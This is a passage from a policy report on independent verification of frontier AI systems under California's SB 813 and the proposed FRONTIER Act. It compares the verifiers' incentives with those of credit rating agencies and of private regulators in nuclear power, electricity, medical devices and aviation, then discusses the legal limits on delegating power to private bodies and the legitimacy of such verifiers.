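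In the reply *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl doubts that verification can stay out of politics, noting that people still fight over vaccines even though they are safe. Scholl's main objection is economic. The government had recognised the rating agencies, just as it would license IVOs, but they would have lost business immediately if they had refused to rate doubtful securities. Their punishment came years later and never threatened their survival.

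Penalties for auditors can be small too. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Scholl adds that Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators penalise a company without giving up the fees it pays, but that Fathom's version of the model does not include this power.

Fathom expects customers to help keep verifiers strict. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes AI companies volunteering for verification partly to earn "a trusted signal". Scholl replies that buyers do not always want strict checks. Home buyers want a house to meet the fire code because they could die in a fire, but a business that buys an AI system may bear little of the harm the system could do to others. It may even prefer a developer that spends its money on new features. This objection is weaker for hospitals and banks, which could be sued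 themselves, but it applies well to catastrophic risks.

Scholl's most important point is that random assignment by the government, which reformers also proposed for rating agencies, would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier but would also stop verifiers from competing for clients. That competition is supposed to make them improve their methods. Without assignment, Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

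Scholl is right that a legislature cannot have both random assignment and free choice of verifier, but verifiers could still compete in other ways. With a fixed fee, a verifier that finds a cheaper method keeps the savings. The government could also pay accurate verifiers more, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or assign them more developers. Either reward would require a reliable way to measure accuracy. Without one, random assignment would stop developers from shopping for leniency but give verifiers little reason to improve.

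### Which remedies would help?

The simplest remedy is to ban fees that depend on the result. The version of SB 813 that Newsom signed in September 2026 does this for IVOs, and the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would do it for the yearly compliance audits. But in the licence example, every client pays the same $2 million whatever the verifier concludes, and the verifier can still profit from being lax because it wants to keep the client next year. A similar 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required clients to pay for ratings up front, but clients could still choose which agency to hire.

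*Pooled fees* go further by having developers pay into a common fund, from which the government or a trustee pays the verifiers. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about a new organisation that sets standards for AI audits, also calls for funding that does not depend on the companies being audited. But a pool does little if developers can still choose their verifiers, because lenient verifiers will attract more clients and receive more money from the pool.

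Random assignment removes that choice. In the licence example, a strict verifier would then keep all ten clients, but a lax one would still save money on testing. Suppose thorough testing costs an extra $300,000 per client per year. With assigned clients, a verifier would profit from being lax only if its chance of losing the licence were below 30%, compared with 64% when clients can leave.

Assigning verifiers suits compulsory schemes better than voluntary ones, because a developer that dislikes its verifier can leave a voluntary scheme. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would already license IVOs, so Congress could let the same official assign them. Each verifier would need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where such learning is expensive. Verifiers with ties to a developer would have to be excluded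 from that developer's draw.

Finance has little experience with assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign rating agencies to new complex securities, but the final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

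Rechecks make the other remedies more effective by catching lax verifiers more often and sooner. A government could have a second team repeat one in five assessments, as in Gujarat, without waiting for harm to occur. In the four-term example, catching a lax verifier after one term instead of three lowers the break-even chance from 80% to 27%. The second team would need the same access to the developer's models and records as the first, and should not depend on the same clients. Rechecks would be most useful for tests with clear results, such as whether a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests.

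A legislature could also let injured people sue a careless verifier. The verifier in the licence example earns an extra $24 million over two terms by being lax, if it never loses its licence. If it had a 5% chance of having to pay for a disaster, it would have to expect a bill of at least $480 million for strictness to be the better choice. A firm that earns $20 million a year could not pay that without insurance. Liability would therefore work best with compulsory insurance, which would also give the insurer a reason to examine the verifier's methods. The near-total immunity in the FRONTIER Act would remove this incentive to be strict.

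AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. Insurers would assess the risk, and would lose their own money if they were too lenient. At present they often lack the information to assess it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safety measures those customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims.

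Insurers would therefore need verifiers too, but they could choose and pay the verifiers themselves, and an insurer has no use for a falsely reassuring report. Delay would still be a problem, because an insurer that charges too little to cover a rare disaster attracts customers and makes a profit every year until the disaster happens.

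## How have private regulators performed in hazardous industries?

When an auditor or rating agency is lax, investors lose money. Nuclear power, electricity, medical devices and aviation also rely partly on private checks, and in these industries a missed problem can kill people.

| Industry | Who sets the rules? | Who inspects? | Who can punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the legal minimum; an industry institute sets higher standards | Both | The NRC can fine or close a plant; the institute relies on ratings, other executives and insurers |
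| Electricity grid, US | A private corporation, subject to a federal commission's approval | The corporation and its regional bodies | The same bodies, through fines that the commission can review |
| Medical devices, Europe | EU law in outline, standards organisations in detail | Private certifiers that manufacturers choose and pay | The certifier can withdraw a certificate; national authorities can ban the product |
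| Airliners, US | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Largely the manufacturer's own employees, on the FAA's behalf | The FAA |

### Nuclear power: inspection by other utilities

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended stricter federal rules but also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

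The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked in about 2010. A team of around 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site examining maintenance, training and the way staff corrected their own mistakes. They also watched operators during simulator exercises.

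INPO then gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president revealed them to the chief executives of all 26 utilities at a private meeting. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, about 40% of the total.

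Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO, because the mutual company that insures their plants charged less for plants with better grades. INPO membership is legally voluntary but nearly compulsory in practice, since a utility that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, which none ever tried to do.

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it needs the NRC for the hardest cases. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company responded poorly, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

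A board of utility executives resembles the dealer-controlled NASD, which ignored price-fixing on Nasdaq, but the incentives were different. Nasdaq dealers all profited from wide spreads, whereas one nuclear utility's carelessness can hurt the others, because a serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, points out that the utilities are also linked financially, since the federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers.

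### How much of the improvement is INPO's?

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. Slides on the website of CSIS, a think tank, compare a typical plant in the 1980s with one about 30 years after INPO's founding. Output rose from 63% to 91% of the maximum, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

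The improvement continued after 2000, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The yearly number of "accident precursors", failures or events that raise the risk of a serious accident, fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise.

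INPO's contribution is hard to judge because every American utility with a nuclear plant joined it, leaving no plants for comparison. The NRC also changed its approach at the same time. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell note that it inspected more often after Three Mile Island, demanded more detailed reports, and in the late 1980s kept several plants shut for years.

Changes in ownership may also have improved safety. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the others over time and found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected problems in the data and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were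 excluded. New ownership is therefore a weak rival explanation, but stricter federal oversight remains a strong one. Peach Bottom suggests that INPO and the NRC achieved more together than either would have alone.

Both missed a dangerous problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the owner, FirstEnergy, to postpone a shutdown for inspection. An NRC task force later concluded that the plant, the industry and the agency had all failed to properly review earlier leaks of this kind.

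INPO's confidential report on Davis-Besse blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that the same attitude might exist at other plants. The public learned of the report only through a leak to the New York Times, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002). Confidentiality encourages a plant's staff to be candid with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is strict enough.

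For most of its history, INPO has worked alongside a regulator that did its own inspections. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own, although the NRC sometimes did not issue a safety warning when INPO had already issued one.

That backing is now shrinking. On 25 March 2026 the NRC adopted a plan that, with related changes, cuts its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cites 25 years of better performance and is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. It has also lost experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined.

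An anonymous NRC employee told CNN that they did not expect another major accident, because the industry takes safety seriously, but that they did expect inspectors to miss more problems (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). Good results under both INPO and federal inspection do not prove that either is unnecessary. The next few years may show how well INPO works with less federal inspection.

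### Electricity: from voluntary standards to fines

FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, also ran power lines in northern Ohio. On 14 August 2003, several of them sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed, while a software fault silenced the alarms in its control room. The failure spread to other networks and cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada.

A joint American and Canadian inquiry found that FirstEnergy had violated the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body founded in 1968. Compliance was voluntary, so the council could not punish anyone. The inquiry's main recommendation was to make the standards mandatory and attach penalties.

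In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one private "electric reliability organization" if it met certain criteria. FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Council on 20 July 2006, according to its *Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessments; Withdrawal* (2024). The council had become the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) by the time its first binding standards took effect in June 2007.

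The system works as follows:

1. Industry experts draft a standard, such as how far branches must be from a power line. Power companies, large customers and others vote on it, and it needs a two-thirds majority. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, then adopts it.
2. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem, but cannot write one itself.
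3. NERC and its regional bodies check whether companies comply. No company can opt out or pick a different regulator.
4. They can fine violators, originally up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC can review any fine, and can also impose its own. In 2019, for example, one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of cybersecurity standards.
5. NERC has to keep meeting the criteria for certification, and must prove this to FERC in periodic assessments, as FERC's *Revisions to Regulations on Electric Reliability Organization Performance Assessments* (2021) explains.

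NERC is the closest of the four arrangements to a certified private regulator with enforcement powers. Like an MRO, it needs a public agency's approval, but it can also punish companies, and FERC reviews each of its standards. INPO, by contrast, has no government licence, Europe's certifiers cannot fine anyone, and Boeing's inspectors worked for Boeing. NERC has no competitors, which makes it more like FINRA than like a regulator in Hadfield and Clark's market.

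Nobody else is ready to do NERC's work, so FERC can hardly threaten to abolish it and makes smaller corrections instead. In 2014 FERC found that NERC still qualified for certification but gave it further instructions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Order on NERC Five-Year Performance Assessment* (2014). FERC also noted that NERC and its regional bodies were devoting markedly more resources to compliance and enforcement. FERC renewed its approval of NERC in 2020.

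In the two decades after 2003, no cascading blackout of that size hit the US. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such events were rare even when the standards were voluntary, and grid operators have also installed better monitoring equipment.

NERC's clearest failure was on cold weather. Power plants froze in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, and investigators from FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later, plants and gas supplies in Texas froze again, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. The first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023, although NERC could have written binding rules at any time in that decade and FERC could have demanded them. The delay may be partly because the companies that would pay for a new standard are among those who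 vote on it.

### Medical devices: the PIP implant fraud

A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that a European country authorises to check products against EU law. To sell high-risk medical devices anywhere in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body that it chooses and pays.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose a German company, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its breast implants. PIP then filled many of them with industrial-grade silicone, which was cheaper than the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received the implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

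TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP had time to hide the cheap gel. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* argues that PIP systematically concealed the evidence and that a notified body had to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not test its products.

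Comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales might have exposed the company anyway, because the two were clearly out of line (Jones Day, 2019). TÜV's French affiliate had stated that it had checked the raw material records. France's highest civil court ruled in October 2018 that the affiliate should therefore have investigated further.

The courts took years to decide who was responsible:

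- A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women.
- An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in July 2015, as Hielard and Taix (2018) report.
- In February 2017, in a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules, they had to take all necessary steps.
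- The French ruling of October 2018 sent the claims against TÜV back for a new trial.
- In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable to some of the claimants. It dismissed the claims of many others, a point that TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) emphasises.

That judgment came eleven years after the fraud was discovered, which is too long for the threat of a lawsuit to deter careless certifiers much.

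The EU replaced its rules in 2017, partly in response to PIP. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their products. National and EU experts jointly examine a notified body's staff and procedures before a country can authorise it, and every existing body had to apply again.

The stricter rules created a shortage of certifiers. Europe had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012, but only 36 had approval under the new regulation by early 2023. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates, and the bodies had issued 1,990. The EU feared that hospitals would run out of safe, established devices, so in 2023 it extended the deadline for older products to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Some weak certifiers should probably have lost their role, but regulators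 tightened the entry test faster than the remaining firms could expand.

### Aviation: Boeing checks Boeing

The FAA has long lacked the staff to check every part of a new airliner's design itself, and Congress has told it to delegate some of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets selected Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, review designs and tests on its behalf while Boeing continues to pay their salaries.

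The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included assessing MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When the sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

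The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found repeated, serious failures by Boeing and the FAA. Boeing was under pressure to finish the aircraft quickly and withheld information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, although federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA about the test. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee also found that a Boeing authorized representative raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA.

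The aircraft had met the FAA's formal requirements, but the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called it "compliant and not safe" (Good Morning America). A review that checks each requirement separately can miss a danger in how the parts work together, particularly when the people who understand the new part work for the company seeking approval.

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation, warning that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's remarkable safety, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The MAX is a strong argument against delegating the newest and least understood features to the manufacturer, but a poor one against all delegation, because flying became very safe while the FAA delegated much of its work.

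Congress largely took this view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA must approve the appointment of authorized representatives, and manufacturers may not interfere with them. The Act also restricts the FAA from delegating certification of new critical features until it has reviewed them, including the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

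These changes did not end the conflict of interest. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's representatives could still face retaliation for raising concerns. The FAA took over the final safety sign-off of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and handed part of that work back to Boeing in September 2025.

### Why the results differed, and what AI shares

Hazardous industries differ in how much one company's accident harms the others. A badly run reactor endangers the whole nuclear industry, and a badly run power line can black out neighbouring networks. Other implant makers, however, could gain customers from PIP's collapse, and Airbus could gain them from Boeing's troubles. AI developers are somewhere in between. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them, but a smaller failure may just send customers to a competitor.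 AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, but legislators could create one by making every frontier developer contribute to the cost of a disaster that any of them causes.

**Frequent, measurable failures.** INPO could compare nuclear plants by their emergency shutdowns without waiting for an accident, and engineers can estimate how close each incident came to damaging a reactor's core. By contrast, PIP's breast implants could take years to rupture, and Boeing's 737 MAX had flown for less than 18 months before the first crash. AI systems produce many small failures, such as complying with dangerous requests. Verifiers can count these failures, but nobody knows how much reducing them lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

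These cases suggest that private regulators need a public agency behind them with both legal powers and technical expertise. The NRC could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, and FERC can reject NERC's standards. The FAA had similar legal powers over Boeing but did not know enough about MCAS, the company's flight-control software, to use them. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, also points to Japan, where regulators effectively let the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant inspect itself before the 2011 disaster. SB 813 as enacted gives California's agency power over verifiers but none over AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would add emergency powers over developers, but the new federal office would still need experts to use them well.

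American utilities cannot replace INPO or NERC with a more lenient competitor, whereas PIP could choose its certifier and Boeing relied on its own employees. This pattern is awkward for the theory of regulatory markets, because neither case with a good record depended on private regulators competing for clients. Four cases cannot settle the question, especially since INPO and NERC also had most of the other advantages.

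**Willingness to share information.** INPO sends one utility's engineers into another's plant and circulates the lessons without naming the site. The oil spill commission thought this would be harder in oil drilling, where companies use more varied technology and guard it from competitors. It still recommended a similar body for the oil industry, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group. In 2011, the industry instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

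INPO now faces the same difficulty with start-ups designing new kinds of reactor, and is writing nondisclosure agreements so that they will talk to it (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Frontier AI resembles the older nuclear industry in having few enough chief executives to fit easily in one room. But an engineer from one AI company who inspected another would see valuable trade secrets, and regular meetings between competitors could break antitrust law. An AI version of INPO would therefore need more permanent staff and fewer borrowed ones, and would have to pay salaries close to those at AI companies.

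## Who gives a private regulator its authority, and to whom does it answer?

FINRA can end a broker's career, and INPO helped end the careers of several nuclear executives, yet the public elects nobody at either organisation. Even if the law permits this, the public may have little reason to accept a private regulator's decisions. A regulator that the public trusts can still make mistakes that nobody has the power to correct.

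### What the federal courts allow

American courts let private bodies advise the government, run tests for it and draft its rules, but object when the government hands them the final decision. This principle, the *private nondelegation doctrine*, comes mainly from two disputes about coal.

In 1935 Congress let companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal set maximum working hours by agreement with representatives of more than half of the country's miners. The agreement then bound the other companies in the scheme. Joining was officially optional, but a company that stayed out paid ten times as much tax on its coal. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let some companies make rules for others whose interests might be opposed to theirs.

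Congress tried again in 1937, this time letting boards of coal producers propose minimum prices that a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission, which set the prices.

The Court reasoned similarly in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, schools, libraries and poor households. A private nonprofit estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. The challengers argued that the nonprofit had the real power. The Court disagreed by 6 votes to 3, because the FCC appointed the nonprofit's board, approved its budget and made the final decision. Justice Ketanji Brown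 Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule.

Punishment is harder to delegate than estimates or draft rules. In 2020 Congress had a private authority write and enforce national rules on doping and safety in horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in 2022 that the law was unconstitutional because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St Louis upheld the amended law, but in 2024 the New Orleans court upheld only the authority's rulemaking power, because the authority could still investigate and punish people on its own, with the FTC stepping in only afterwards. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three decisions on the amended law, without saying which was right, and told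 the appeals courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*.

FINRA met a similar objection in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had accused Alpine, a brokerage, of breaking an earlier disciplinary order and wanted to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and would probably have put Alpine out of business. The appeals court in Washington, DC, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the case. The preliminary ruling let the fast-track hearing go ahead and did not limit FINRA's other powers. In 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

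### Would the AI schemes survive a challenge?

Under SB 813 of 2025, the Attorney General could accept or refuse an MRO's plan but could not change it, a weakness the bill shared with the first horseracing law. The bill's defenders could have replied that no developer had to hire an MRO. A developer that stayed out would have kept its existing legal position, whereas a coal company outside the 1935 scheme paid a heavy tax.

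This reply does not help people injured by a certified product. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's example of the fatal car accident, the pedestrian's family would have lost most of its right to sue because a private body had certified the software. The family had no part in choosing that body and no way to challenge its decision. A legislature may change the law of negligence, but here private organisations would have decided, product by product, whose claims the change blocked. The May 2025 version, which CalMatters reproduces, was safer because the Attorney General would have set minimum requirements for plans and an injured person could have overcome the legal presumption with evidence.

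The federal FRONTIER Act makes a verifier compulsory, but an IVO would only assess and recommend. Federal officials would decide whether to require corrections or stop a model. That resembles the arrangement in *Adkins*, as long as officials examine the IVO's findings instead of approving them automatically. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge because they could collect fines. After *Alpine*, a legislature that copied their model would be wise to let a public agency review any severe penalty before it took effect.

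SB 813 as enacted offers few grounds for a challenge. Sen. Jerry McNerney describes it as a voluntary framework, and an IVO's conclusions do not bind anyone. A judge or jury can consider an audit and still reject it.

### California's own rule

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds the states, although the doctrine about Congress's powers does not. The Supreme Court has used that guarantee against local laws that gave private people power over their neighbours. In 1928 it struck down a Seattle ordinance under which a charity needed the consent of nearby property owners to build a home for the elderly poor.

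California's courts have their own test for unlawful delegation. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court said that a legislature must settle the fundamental issues itself and provide a way to ensure that others carry out its policy. The city of Alhambra had refused either to adopt a proposed ordinance tying its firefighters' pay to pay in Los Angeles or to put it on the ballot. The court held that the ordinance would not delegate power unlawfully, because adopting it would itself settle the basic policy and the Los Angeles authorities had no reason to overpay their own firefighters.

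Three years later, in *Bayside Timber v. Board of Supervisors*, a state appeals court applied the principle to a regulated industry. California had let timber owners and operators write the logging rules for their own districts. The court found this unconstitutional, partly because the people writing the rules had a financial interest in them.

An MRO truly independent of AI companies would have avoided the timber owners' conflict of interest. The first part of the test was the greater danger for the 2025 bill, because the March text left the MROs and the Attorney General to decide how much risk is acceptable, which looks like a fundamental issue. The coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that the bill would "privatize government regulatory authority" over a critical part of the economy. It wanted legislators to write much clearer definitions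 before private bodies made such decisions.

### Supervision and independence pull apart

The courts' approach makes it hard to keep verifiers free of politics. A private body with regulatory power is legally secure only if a government agency controls it, and elected politicians may control that agency.

In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, which gives the President more control over federal regulators. *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* treats the ruling as an argument for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its author, Freedman, thinks the agencies' independence was always partly an illusion, because commissioners who defied a president risked their careers. Freedman proposes that IVOs and a federal testing centre measure what AI systems can do and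 how dangerous they are, while elected institutions decide how safe the systems must be and what happens to a company that falls short.

This is also Freedman's answer to the objection about private power. IVOs would "only measure and assess", as financial auditors and product-safety laboratories do, while government would keep every decision to fine or stop a company. The argument is sound for a body that reports test results. It applies less well to the FRONTIER Act, because under that bill an IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It did not apply to the MRO of 2025, whose certificate would have changed people's legal rights.

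### Why should the public accept a verifier's decisions?

The legal scholar Julia Black set out an influential account of legitimacy in a 2008 article about regulation that many public and private bodies share. On this account, a regulator is legitimate if the people it governs, and the people it claims to protect, believe that it has a right to govern. Black groups the reasons they may have into four kinds:

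- legal, for example that the regulator follows the law and treats people fairly;
- democratic, that it represents the public or answers to it;
- moral, that it pursues the right ends;
- practical, that it is expert and effective.

Different groups accept a regulator for different reasons, so it may lose one group's support by satisfying another. A verifier that published all its findings would please consumer groups, but companies might stop trusting it with their secrets. Acceptance can also be misplaced, as when investors trusted triple-A ratings on mortgage securities until 2007.

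Supporters of AI verifiers most often appeal to the verifiers' expertise. That argument is weak for now, because California has not yet designated an IVO and there is no track record to examine. Omidyar Network made a democratic argument in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It said the state would set outcomes such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and independent experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. Hadfield and Clark also base the legitimacy of the whole model on the government setting the outcomes.

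Measurement also involves value judgements. Suppose a verifier tests a medical chatbot and reports that two answers in every 10,000 could kill a patient. Legislators can decide whether that rate is acceptable. But the verifier has already chosen the questions and decided whether to include patients who write poor English and whether a missing warning makes an answer dangerous. Different choices might have produced a rate of 20 in 10,000. A legislature cannot settle every detail in advance, but it can require the verifier to publish its choices and can let an agency overrule the most important ones.

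The June 2026 version of SB 813 gave more guidance. An IVO would have checked that a system's risk was "appropriate" in light of its purpose, its likely uses and misuses, the people it affected, and how severe and how likely the harm was. The bill did not specify how to weigh these factors, for example whether a chatbot for lonely teenagers should meet a stricter standard than one for lawyers, and how much stricter. A state commission would have settled that in its published standards. The enacted law leaves each IVO to propose its own methods, and companies are free to ignore the standard that results.

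Ball answers the democratic objection by arguing that if nobody writes standards in advance, the first ones will come from whichever judges and juries happen to receive the case, with no particular expertise in AI. Jurors are unelected too, but they come from the public, have no client to please and hear both sides, and the losing side can appeal. A private regulator would need comparable safeguards.

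### Who counts as a stakeholder?

One possible safeguard is to give the affected groups a voice, as the word "multistakeholder" implies, but the state then has to choose the groups. Civil society was split over SB 813 in April 2025, with academics and civil-society experts supporting the bill and the coalition of public-interest groups opposing it. An official filling a single civil-society seat could have changed the balance of an MRO's board by choosing someone from one side or the other.

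FCC rules reserve places on the board of the nonprofit in *Consumers' Research* for telephone companies, schools, libraries, rural health-care providers and low-income consumers, among others. These groups nominate candidates, and the chair of the FCC appoints the members. This links the members both to the people they represent and to a public official. But the FCC decided which interests deserved a place, and such a list would be harder to draw up for AI, which affects almost everyone.

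The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies, relies on procedural rules that require open participation, an answer to every objection and a right of appeal. On a committee that writes safety standards, no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats. TechNet recommended ANSI to California as a model in 2025. The working groups under the enacted SB 813 have no limit on one group's share of the seats, although they must include engineers from competing AI companies.

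Public meetings and comment periods can improve a decision and expose bad reasons for it. They cannot fully replace elections, because the people with time to take part are rarely typical of the public. A company can pay a team to comment on every draft, but a patient who may one day rely on a diagnostic program probably does not know the draft exists. These procedures work best on technical questions, such as how often to repeat a test. Voters should be able to punish someone for a decision such as whether to accept a small chance of disaster in return for cheaper medicine.

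### Who can correct a mistake?

The answer depends on who is complaining. The table compares the first and last versions of SB 813.

| Who objects? | MRO, March 2025 | IVO, enacted 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company that disagrees with a finding | No appeal in the bill; it could apply to another MRO | No appeal in the law; it can hire another IVO or ignore the finding |
| An organisation that the state refuses to designate | No appeal in the bill; it could ask a court to review the Attorney General's decision | No appeal in the law; it can ask a court to review the agency's decision |
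| A person whom an AI product injures | A certificate blocks most claims | The person can sue and dispute the audit |
| A member of the public who finds the standards too weak | No right to comment on an MRO's standards | Probably a right to comment on the agency's criteria, but none to comment on an IVO's methods |

The public probably has a right to comment on the Government Operations Agency's rules, although SB 813 does not mention one. California's general rulemaking law covers almost any rule that an agency applies to everyone in the same position. It gives the public at least 45 days to comment, requires the agency to respond, and allows a court to review the result. The California Chamber of Commerce asked for clarity on whether this procedure would apply when the bill still proposed a standards commission, but the final text neither exempts the agency nor confirms that it is covered.

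Courts can also intervene when a private body has great power over someone's livelihood. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer removed a doctor from its lists of preferred doctors without a hearing. California's Supreme Court held that an insurer with enough power over doctors' incomes must follow a fair procedure. A developer could make the same argument against a verifier if customers came to insist on that verifier's approval, but the argument would fail if the developer could easily use another verifier.

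Reports are the main check on an IVO, but an IVO may redact even the copy of its annual report that goes to the agency and the Legislature, so its supervisors may see no more than an outsider would. The enacted text, which GovBuddy prints, does not say who may overrule a redaction, and it does not require anyone to publish the report.

Anthropic proposed a stricter approach for frontier developers in June 2026. An outside evaluator would read the developer's full risk report and say in a published review whether the developer had good reason to redact parts of the public version, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the report's main claims. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets and security, but the developer could not otherwise stop the evaluator from publishing criticism. A state could adapt this to verifiers by letting an official read an IVO's unredacted report and decide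 which omissions were justified.

### Why a state may hesitate to revoke a licence

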